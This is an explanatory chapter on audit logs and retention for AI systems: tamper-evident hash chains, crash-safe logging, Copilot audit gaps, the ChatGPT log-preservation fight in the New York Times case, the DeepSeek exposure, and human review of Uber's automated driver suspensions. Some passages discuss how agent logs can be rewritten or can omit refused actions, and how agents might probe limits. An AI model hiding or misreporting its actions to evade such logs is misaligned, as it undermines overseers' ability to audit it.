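| 1 | 09:14, Amir, read Pricing.docx | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:20, Beth, read Restructuring.docx | 7c1e and entry 2 | 2fa9 |
| 3 | 09:31, Amir, read Minutes.docx | 2fa9 and entry 3 | b604 |

Each code depends on the one before, so the last code, called the head, depends on every entry. The keeper of the log signs the head with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The keeper then gives the signed head to an outsider, such as the customer's auditor, who stores it with the date.

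If someone later changes "Restructuring.docx" in entry 2 to "Holidays.docx", anyone who recomputes the codes gets 91d3 for entry 2 where the log has 2fa9, so the change is visible. A more careful forger would also replace that code, recompute the code for entry 3, which becomes 5e77, and sign the new head. Signing requires the secret key, which the keeper has. The whole log is then consistent, and only the auditor's copy of b604 exposes the forgery.

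The deposit also reveals a deletion at the end of the log. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but its head is 2fa9 and the auditor holds b604. The keeper can still rewrite entries made since the last deposit, so hourly deposits leave up to an hour of entries unprotected.

Like the signed receipts for the hiring tool, the chain can't reveal that an entry was never written or was false when written. If Copilot reads the restructuring file for Beth and writes no entry, as could happen before the August 2025 fix, the chain contains only Amir's two reads and every later check succeeds. If a fault makes the software write "Holidays.docx" in the original 09:20 entry, the checks also succeed, and the valid signature may make people more likely to believe the false entry.

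### Proofs for a long log

To check one entry against the head of a simple chain, an auditor has to recompute every code from that entry onwards, which takes the full text of all the later entries. Larger systems use a Merkle tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the resulting codes in pairs until one code, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs under that root, the keeper supplies only the neighbouring code at each level.

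In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of this kind for AI agents that run on a person's own computer. With 10,000 entries, the tree has 14 levels of pairing, so a proof is 14 codes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. Doubling the log adds one code to each proof. Zhang recorded five actions, altered the third directly in the database, and found that its proof no longer matched the root. The median time to record an action was about 1.3 milliseconds or less, and the system handled roughly 400 actions a second.

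Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole tree. Detecting this would require storing the roots elsewhere, which the system supports but does not yet do. The log also records what the agent reports about its actions without checking it. In a test with 20 attempted actions, the log recorded the 15 that were allowed but not the five that the system refused. The Orange Book required entries to state whether an event succeeded because failures matter to an investigator. Zhang argues that a budget on each agent's actions discourages probing instead, but the published design rejects a forbidden action before it charges the budget, so that deterrent looks weak.

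### What survives a crash

A log entry can also be lost without tampering. When a program writes to a file, the operating system often holds the data in memory before writing it to disk. If the power fails first, the entry is lost, even though the program has already treated the write as complete.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures the overhead of avoiding such gaps. Its prototype applies a rule to each request to an AI system, records the decision, and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached the disk. The measurements below are medians for four parallel workers on one Apple computer.

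| Before it answers, the system | Delay per decision | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decides and records nothing | 0.0009 ms | 1.7 million |
| Records and signs, with the data possibly still in memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Also forces the record's data onto the disk | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Also forces the file's descriptive details onto the disk | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system more than a hundred times slower. Much of the 16-millisecond delay was queueing, since the delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight, while throughput stayed near 243 decisions a second. The prototype puts every record in a single sequence, so it can only write them one at a time.

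A language model usually takes seconds to answer a question about the Leeds office, so nobody would notice another 16 milliseconds. At 240 decisions a second, one log could record about 20 million a day, far more than the staff of most companies would generate. A provider that serves millions of people would need many logs in parallel, and would then have to show that none of them was missing.

After a crash, the prototype discards a half-written final record, does not accept damage in any complete record, and checks that no sequence numbers are missing. Opening and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second. If a write fails while the system is running, the prototype stops instead of skipping a number, much as an automated lane keeping system must return control to the driver when its recorder fails.

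Beshane's guarantee holds only if the disk has stored data when it reports having done so. The tests covered half-written and damaged records but not an actual power cut. The prototype can't detect a request that bypasses the recorder, and its operator could leave out records before sealing them into a signed batch, show different versions to different people, or restore an older valid copy. Sealing a batch of 100,000 records took less than a tenth of a second, so computing time is no reason to make deposits rarely. These results come from one author testing one simple rule on one machine. Beshane also admits that an earlier paper on the system reported performance that its released prototype did not reproduce.

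### Finding an entry that isn't there

Sequence numbers expose a deleted entry but not one that never got a number. To find those, a company needs a second record of the same events, made by a different part of the system. For an office assistant the natural candidate is the file store, which has to supply the files. An auditor would take every read that the store attributes to the assistant and look for the matching entry in the assistant's log:

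| Time | File store: read by the assistant | Assistant's log |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Pricing.docx, for Amir | Pricing.docx, for Amir |
| 09:20 | Restructuring.docx, for Beth | No file listed |
| 09:31 | Minutes.docx, for Amir | Minutes.docx, for Amir |

The 09:20 row shows the kind of gap Korman found. The comparison works only if the store logs the assistant's reads separately, and Pistachio's account suggests that an ordinary customer can't count on that. When someone reads a file through Copilot in Microsoft 365, the log records a Copilot interaction, not a normal file-access event. Korman thinks this is right, since the user never opened the file, but it means that if the Copilot entry leaves out the reference to the file, the rest of the log may not show the read either.

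An assistant that answers from passages copied into the index last week may not touch the file store at all, so the search service would have to keep the second record. The two records would also disagree for harmless reasons. A search might scan passages from 30 files and use three, and the company has to decide whether the other 27 count as read. Counting only the three leaves out files that the software processed, but counting all 30 fills the log with files that the user learned nothing from.

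Microsoft 365 also records Copilot activity outside the audit log. According to Office365ITPros, each user's mailbox holds compliance records of Copilot conversations, which now list the files consulted, and a programming interface returns the history of interactions. An administrator could search these records for answers that discuss a file missing from the audit entry. But Microsoft's software writes all of them, so a fault early enough in the process could cause the same omission in each.

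Planted files avoid that dependence. The administrator creates a document about an invented project, has a test account ask Copilot about it every day, and checks that the log lists the document. Project Bunny was a planted email of this sort, and Korman's discovery came from a similar test. The requests have to vary, because most were logged correctly even while the fault existed. A long run of successful tests makes gaps less likely but does not rule them out.

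Companies also have a reason not to want a complete log. Office365ITPros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot consulted certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant. A single question that made Copilot scan thirty documents could bring all thirty into the case. Log entries that would let a company trace a leak can therefore also add to its legal costs for as long as it keeps them.

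## ChatGPT's stored conversations: the conflict between keeping and deleting logs

Lawyers in a US copyright case have demanded far more than thirty documents from ChatGPT's records. The New York Times sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles. Other publishers joined later, including the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune. They want to show that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles in its answers, and the evidence would be in the output logs, the stored conversations between ChatGPT and its users.

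OpenAI normally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it. Its chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), writes in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. The same 30-day limit applies to logs from the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

### The order to stop deleting

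In the United States, a company facing a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of relevant documents, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. The Times reminded OpenAI of this in January 2024. A year later, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, to order OpenAI to keep its output logs. She declined to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

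By May, Wang still had no clear answer, and the publishers had argued that OpenAI was deleting a large number of conversations. On 13 May, her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required the company to "preserve and segregate" all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

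The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a Zero Data Retention agreement. It did not affect API customers with that agreement, because OpenAI never stores their data. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang confirmed that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies. OpenAI says it also did not affect the version for universities.

OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter to the judge the day after the order. It said the order required it to disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the order would add little, since it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations that the publishers hadn't begun to analyse.

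On 16 May, Wang refused to reconsider. OpenAI's argument assumed that deleted conversations resemble the ones users keep. In January, she had questioned that assumption by describing a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

For example, suppose users have had a million conversations and deleted 100,000 of them. If 0.1% of the kept conversations and 1% of the deleted ones reproduce an article, the kept ones contain 900 cases and the deleted ones 1,000. The true rate is 0.19%, but anyone who samples only the kept conversations will estimate 0.1%. A larger sample of kept conversations would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it.

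If the two rates are the same, the deletions do not distort the estimate, and in May 2025 nobody had shown that they differed. People delete chats out of embarrassment, or because they pasted in something about their health or their employer. District Judge Sidney Stein, who supervises the case, nevertheless upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

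A company can delete a saved chat later but can't restore a deleted one, which is a good reason for a short preservation order while someone compares the two groups. Wang had invited proposals for such a comparison. At her direction, OpenAI later searched some of the conversations awaiting deletion, but the results are blacked out in the publishers' public court filings. Keeping everyone's deleted chats for more than four months is harder to justify.

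### The end of the general duty

Wang had told OpenAI at the May hearing that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports. The two sides eventually agreed to end it, and the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the general preservation duty as of 26 September.

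OpenAI still has to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations that users started from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also has to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers listed, wherever the users are. The court's order doesn't explain the list, but many of the domains look like news sites, so the publishers may suspect those sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles.

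Lightcap says the remaining data covers April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it, for legal purposes. OpenAI has not given it to the publishers.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also asked for conversations that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI offered 20 million, citing the technical costs of a larger sample. The publishers accepted the smaller sample as a first step.

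OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample of 20 million conversations and offered instead to search it and produce the relevant ones. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI told its users that their private conversations should not become "collateral" in a dispute over online content. Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026 and found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

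The sample excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill points out. It would therefore not include Wang's paywall user.

### Taking a person out of a conversation

De-identification means removing or replacing the details that link a record to a person. In a table of customers this mostly means deleting the right columns, but in a conversation software has to find the details in running text. OpenAI told the court that chat logs are unstructured, often run to more than 5,000 words and may contain addresses or passwords, according to The Decoder. A simple pattern can catch an email address because it has a recognisable form. For names and places, the software uses a trained model that judges each word from its context.

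Suppose a teacher asks ChatGPT to improve a letter to her employer:

| In the letter | What the software probably does | What a reader can still work out |
|---|---|---|
| "Ellen Marsh, 14 Quay Street" | Replaces the name and address | Nothing |
| "the only physics teacher at the school in Whitby" | Replaces the town | Colleagues who know the story will recognise her |
| "I've been off since my operation in March" | Replaces the month at most | Her medical history, once someone has recognised her |

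No single phrase in the last two rows is an identifier, so a filter that looks for identifiers leaves most of the text in both. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve its answers. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that OpenAI said a Privacy Filter processes the conversations first, but can miss "uncommon identifying information or content with personal significance in context".

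Removing more text can make the data less useful. When OpenAI first produced the sample, on 15 December 2025, its software had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Wang said there were over a thousand per conversation, or about one for every four or five words in a 5,000-word conversation. She said the extra redactions had made the data "unusable". OpenAI had described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but produced a version with fewer of them on 22 January.

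This is a serious problem for news articles because they are full of names, places and dates. One common way to detect copying is to look for runs of identical words. The invented sentence "Governor Hale told reporters in Albany on Tuesday that the bridge would close" has 13 words and therefore nine runs of five consecutive words. If the software replaces the governor's name, the city and the day, the only run left is "that the bridge would close", which many articles about bridges might contain.

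The amount of protection also depends on who holds the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes pseudonymised data, which someone can link to a person again with additional information, from anonymous data, which nobody can link to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. OpenAI still has most of the original conversations linked to user accounts, so it could search for a sentence from the sample and find its author. For OpenAI the sample is therefore at best pseudonymised, and the GDPR still applies to pseudonymised data. The publishers' experts have no accounts to search and work under a confidentiality order, so the main risk there is that a reader recognises someone.

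Companies must tell users about such sharing even if they remove the names first. Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects people's data must inform them (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

### The publishers' request for sanctions

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, under a de-identification procedure that the two sides would agree on. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) published extracts from the ruling. Wang also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared the employee it sent to testify about its data, and the publishers questioned him again in April.

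On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and went on deleting after Wang's order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to tell the jury that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying.

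OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August it told the court that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

The publishers seem to overstate their claim that OpenAI decided complying would be hard and took no steps to do so. The stipulation they signed in October 2025 refers to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to the order, so the dispute is probably about what those tables left out. The number of replaced conversations is more damaging to OpenAI because it comes from OpenAI's own account of the sample. Whether the deletions broke the order depends on when they happened, since the general duty to keep logs ended in September. The publishers say they happened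 while the order was in force.

The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a trial, on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### What data-protection law allows

The conflict arose because American rules on evidence, not an AI law, required OpenAI to keep these conversations. EU legislation creates a similar conflict, because the AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months while the GDPR limits how long anyone may keep personal data.

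The storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The article sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to choose one and be able to justify it. Under Article 17, people can have their data erased, for example when the organisation no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent on which it relied. The exceptions include data that the organisation must keep under EU or national law, and data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

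If the rejected applicant from the hiring example asks the employer to erase her log entries after two months, the employer can refuse, because the AI Act requires it to keep them for at least six months and data-protection law makes an exception for legal duties. After seven months that reason is weaker, and the employer needs another, such as the possibility that she could still sue. The AI Act also makes an exception to its six-month rule where other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. In practice a company can usually rely on the legal duty for the first six months, and after that it has to show that it still needs the logs for a specific purpose.

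Article 18 of the GDPR would have suited the applicant better than the right to erasure, because it lets her ask the employer to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim. But she would have had to ask before the July clean-up, and she didn't learn about the career gaps until September.

These rules make it hard to justify keeping deleted conversations because of an American court order. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state. The exception for legal claims has no such limit, but it covers only data needed for the claim. A copyright case can justify keeping a conversation that reproduces a Times article, but it's difficult to see how it could justify keeping a deleted conversation about someone's divorce. These limits are a likely reason the parties released the European data, though the stipulation doesn't give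 one.

### Keeping less of each conversation

Regulators and standards bodies mostly deal with the conflict by dividing a log into parts with different rules. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep access logs for between six months and a year. The ISO/IEC draft on logging asks them to decide formally who may read, write or delete entries. A company that offered a chatbot could combine these ideas as follows:

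| Store | Content | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Questions and answers | 30 days after deletion by the user | The user until deletion; a few named employees |
| Event log | Time, model version, type of event, reference number | One year | Security staff and auditors |
| Identity list | The account behind each reference number | One year | Two named officers |
| Legal hold | Copies of conversations that a particular claim concerns | Until the claim ends | The legal team |

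Someone who steals the event log learns little about anyone, and an auditor can still check which model version was running on a given day. But the design doesn't give the publishers the evidence they need, because once the conversation is deleted, the event log shows that an account received an answer at 10:05 but not whether the answer copied an article.

The publishers argue that OpenAI could have searched each month's conversations for their articles and kept the matches before deleting the rest. In January 2025, OpenAI told the court that it lacked the technology to preserve only the conversations that refer to the publishers' content. The publishers now say that this was false and that OpenAI was already running such searches for its own purposes. If they are right, the court could have issued a much narrower order from the start, and OpenAI could have erased most users' deleted chats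 on schedule. But OpenAI would have controlled the search, so the publishers would have needed a way to test it, for example by planting conversations that it should find.

### The DeepSeek database

Stored conversations can also be stolen. In January 2025 Wiz Research, the research team of a cloud security company, found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. Anyone who knew the address could query it from a web browser.

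The database contained more than a million lines of logs, going back to 6 January. Wiz found users' chats in plain text, secret keys that programs use to identify themselves, and details of DeepSeek's internal services. Visitors had full control of the database and could have changed or deleted entries, so the log was not reliable as evidence. DeepSeek quickly closed access after Wiz reported the problem.

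Ordinary access controls would have prevented this. With fail-safe defaults, the database would have denied access to anyone without explicit permission. It should also have accepted connections only from DeepSeek's own network, so that one forgotten password setting would not have exposed it to everyone. Under least privilege, the program that writes the log would have been able to add entries but not read or delete them.

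Logging the secret keys would have been unwise even with access control, because anyone who reads a key in a log gains the permissions of the program it belongs to. Software can remove keys before it writes the entry. A short retention period also limits the damage of a failure, because a thief can take only the entries that haven't been deleted. The exposed lines covered about three weeks.

It is hard to establish afterwards whether anyone else copied the data. That would require a log of who connected to the database, stored where someone with full control of the database could not alter it.

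Stored data can also leak without an attacker. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. In 53 cases, the data included images people had given to ChatGPT, which ended up on image-hosting sites behind unlisted links, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*. OpenAI had already separated the images from the accounts and passed them through a privacy filter, which was the users' main protection once the images had left its systems.

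### Who pays for retention

Because of the preservation order, deleted chats could still be compared with the ones users kept. More than a year later, the order's only public results are a few redacted lines in a court filing. The preserved chats remain in OpenAI's separate store, and the publishers are building their case on other logs.

OpenAI paid for the storage and engineering, but users who were not parties to the case lost privacy, some more than others. Companies with Enterprise contracts kept their usual deletion rules, and API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement had nothing stored. Someone who asked the free version about a medical test had neither protection, and couldn't have known in April 2025 that a deletion requested that month might not take effect.

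OpenAI's privacy objection would be stronger if it kept only what its users needed. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data", Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. The setting that makes conversations eligible for human review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies had read millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI had its own reasons to keep these conversations, apart from any court order, though that doesn't make the publishers' demand proportionate.

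Short retention also has disadvantages, which mostly affect people who learn late that something went wrong, like the rejected applicant. But to keep her entries until September, the employer would also have had to keep the details of the other 211 people it rejected that day, most of whom would never have complained.

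## Platform workers and the right to a human answer

A driver who finds work through a ride-hailing app loses that income as soon as the company closes his account. He needs an answer within days from someone who can reopen it, whereas a rejected job applicant could wait months to complain. Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Even where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. These rules don't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision, so companies have a reason to say that one did.

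### The Uber and Ola judgments

A group of British drivers and a Portuguese driver tested that claim by suing Uber and its competitor Ola in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), supported them. The drivers relied mainly on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

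They asked about the system that matches passengers to drivers, the one that sets the fare in advance, and a score for the probability that a driver is committing fraud, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023). Some drivers had also lost their accounts. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber notified them, without any personal contact, that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud.

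Uber denied that software had made these decisions alone. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber said that software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team investigated using internal protocols and its own experience, and two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention". But in the parallel case against Ola, the same court found that workers had been subject to automated decisions. The drivers' lawyer said he knew of no earlier court finding of this kind, UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reported.

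On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on Uber's staff in three linked judgments. It held that, on the facts, their reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of the drivers' barrister. Under European guidance on Article 22, which Metikoš summarises, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Requiring two employees to agree doesn't show that either looked at anything except the software's flag.

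The company could have shown more with an audit trail that recorded which files each employee opened, how long they spent on the case and how often the team rejected a flag. Those records would distinguish investigating a flag from approving it in two clicks. Without them, a court has only the company's description of its own procedure, and the two Amsterdam courts reached opposite conclusions about that description.

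### What the drivers could find out

The Court of Appeal granted most of the requests for information and refused one driver's. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For a fraud score, that could mean telling the driver that detours and cancelled trips count against a driver and roughly how much each matters, without disclosing the code. Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the court said this could not justify withholding everything.

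The drivers could also obtain their fraud scores and "earnings profiles", according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. The headline is wrong, because the judgments concerned data, not employment status.

Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to fully automated decisions. If an employee makes the final decision but relies heavily on a score, the person affected has just as much reason to want the score explained. The Austrian data-protection authority had taken this broader view in 2020. The EU's Court of Justice moved closer to that view in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it.

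The drivers won their case but still did not get their explanation. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order in the cases of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records penalty payments of €584,000, with another €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. According to the ADCU union's own account, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business.

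A separate complaint led to a much larger fine. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the case passed to the Dutch regulator. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) puts the fine at €824,990,000. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the case covers events from 2018 to 2022. The regulator found that Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, and had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings.

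Uber says it will appeal. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That is a reasonable argument about the size of the fine, but it doesn't help the drivers who were deactivated.

In a 2026 collective claim published on Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by automatically choosing which driver is offered each ride and what it pays. These decisions have to be made too quickly for two employees to discuss each one. If the claim succeeds, Uber may need a legal exception for them and a way for drivers to contest patterns in them, since a single €9 fare is hardly worth appealing.

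### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU has since written more specific rules for this kind of work in *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, such as ride-hailing, food delivery or online translation. Under its best-known rule, a worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. Its rules on automated decisions also protect people who remain self-employed, with one exception.

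| Subject | What the platform must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved for humans | Have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, or any other decision of equivalent detriment | 10(5) |
| Staff who oversee the systems | Employ enough of them, with the competence, training and authority to override; protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job | 10(2) |
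| Explanation | Explain any decision that an automated system took or supported, and name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss it | 11(1) |
| Written reasons | Give them no later than the day on which a suspension, a refusal to pay or a similar decision takes effect | 11(1) |
| Review | Answer a request with a substantiated written reply within two weeks | 11(2) |
| Correction | Correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or pay compensation if that isn't possible, and take steps to avoid repeating it | 11(3) |

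Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act, on human oversight and explanation, set no deadline for a reply. The directive also bars platforms from punishing workers who complain. If a worker establishes facts suggesting that a platform closed her account in retaliation, the platform must prove otherwise. Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence. Data-protection authorities can fine breaches of these rules up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

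Article 11 doesn't apply to "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries, who are broadly people who use an intermediary to sell goods or services to consumers in the course of their trade. The 2019 regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints, but it requires only a reply within a reasonable time. A platform could argue that its self-employed drivers are business users and that the two-week limit doesn't protect them. Courts will have to decide when that argument works, and their decisions will matter most to the people with the weakest contracts. The ban on automated suspensions in Article 10 has no such exception.

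That ban also has no exception for emergencies. The directive's preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on someone's ability to work through it, which seems to include the brief automatic suspensions that Uber defended. The obvious objection is that if a thief takes over a courier's account at 3 a.m., the platform needs an employee on duty to block it. A large platform can afford a night shift, but a small one may struggle to, and may have to find a lighter measure that doesn't stop a genuine courier from working, such as asking for a new login.

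### A suspended courier, day by day

Suppose a courier delivers meals in Vilnius, under a national law that follows the directive's wording. On Monday 1 March 2027 the platform's software flags four of her deliveries as false, because her phone seemed to be 400 metres from the customer when she marked each one complete.

| Date | What happens | What the rules say |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | An employee reads the flag and suspends the account. The courier receives written reasons | A human must decide, and the reasons are due that day |
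| Tuesday 2 March | She calls the contact person, who tells her which four deliveries the platform doubts | She has a right to discuss the facts and reasons |
| Wednesday 3 March | She requests a review and attaches messages in which two customers thank her for the food | The two weeks for the reply begin |
| Monday 15 March | Last day to correct the suspension, if it infringed her rights | Two weeks from the decision |
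| Wednesday 17 March | Last day to answer her | Two weeks from receipt of her request |

The two deadlines start on different days, so the platform could answer her on time on 17 March, admit its mistake, and already be two days late in correcting it. If she had asked for a review on 16 March, the correction deadline would have passed before she asked. The preamble says only that correction should come "without undue delay", which would have been easier to apply. A careful platform would treat the earlier date as the deadline for both.

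Her account stays closed during the review because the directive does not suspend the decision. If she normally earns €70 a day and misses ten working days, she loses €700. Reopening the account doesn't bring that money back, so she would have to claim it under Article 18, which gives workers a right to redress, including compensation, for breaches of the directive.

The duty to correct covers a mistaken decision only if it infringes the worker's rights. The courier would probably meet that condition, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and her recorded location was wrong. An infringement would be harder to show in a dispute about whether she had been rude to a customer.

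Whether the reviewer finds the mistake depends on what he can see. With only the map and the four red dots, he'll probably confirm the suspension. If he can also see the customers' messages and the phone's estimate of its location error, he may notice that all four addresses are among tall buildings, where satellite positions are often unreliable. If he does, he should reopen her account and tell the engineers to stop the rule from relying on poor location readings, or the rule will flag the next courier who delivers there.

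The directive doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who suspended the worker. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but it doesn't specify who must write the reply. It also has no rule on keeping logs, so the location data could be gone by the time she goes to court. If the software is an AI system, the AI Act's logging duties should fill part of that gap from December 2027.

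### Where the rules apply

A directive becomes law for companies in a member state only when that state writes it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which cites a survey by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites the same survey.

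Some other countries already presumed that platform workers are employees. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* mentions laws in Spain from 2021 and Belgium from 2023. But employment status is separate from the right to a written reply within two weeks, so these laws don't guarantee a suspended rider in Madrid the full procedure.

In late November eight governments, including Germany's, hadn't published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take them to court, and in 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in transposing the whistle-blower directive. The fine goes to the EU budget, not to workers. A worker suspended in Berlin normally can't rely on an untransposed directive against a private company, so for now she must rely on the GDPR and German law.

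### Whether human reviewers correct errors

The directive assumes that a person will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. Ben Green questioned that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which compared 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies legitimize faulty algorithms by making them look supervised. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

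His survey predates both the AI Act and the directive, which say more than many older policies did about training, authority and staffing. But neither law adopts his main proposal, and a platform can start relying on its reviewers without showing that they catch errors.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested the assumption on professionals. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 people in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair. If oversight worked, participants should have rejected the discriminatory advice more often.

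Participants were equally likely to follow both systems. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. The quality of the advice therefore mattered more than the presence of a human, at least in this setting.

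A newer American study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), supports this. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when the AI advice was unbiased or absent. When the system favoured one group, participants also favoured it in up to 90% of cases.

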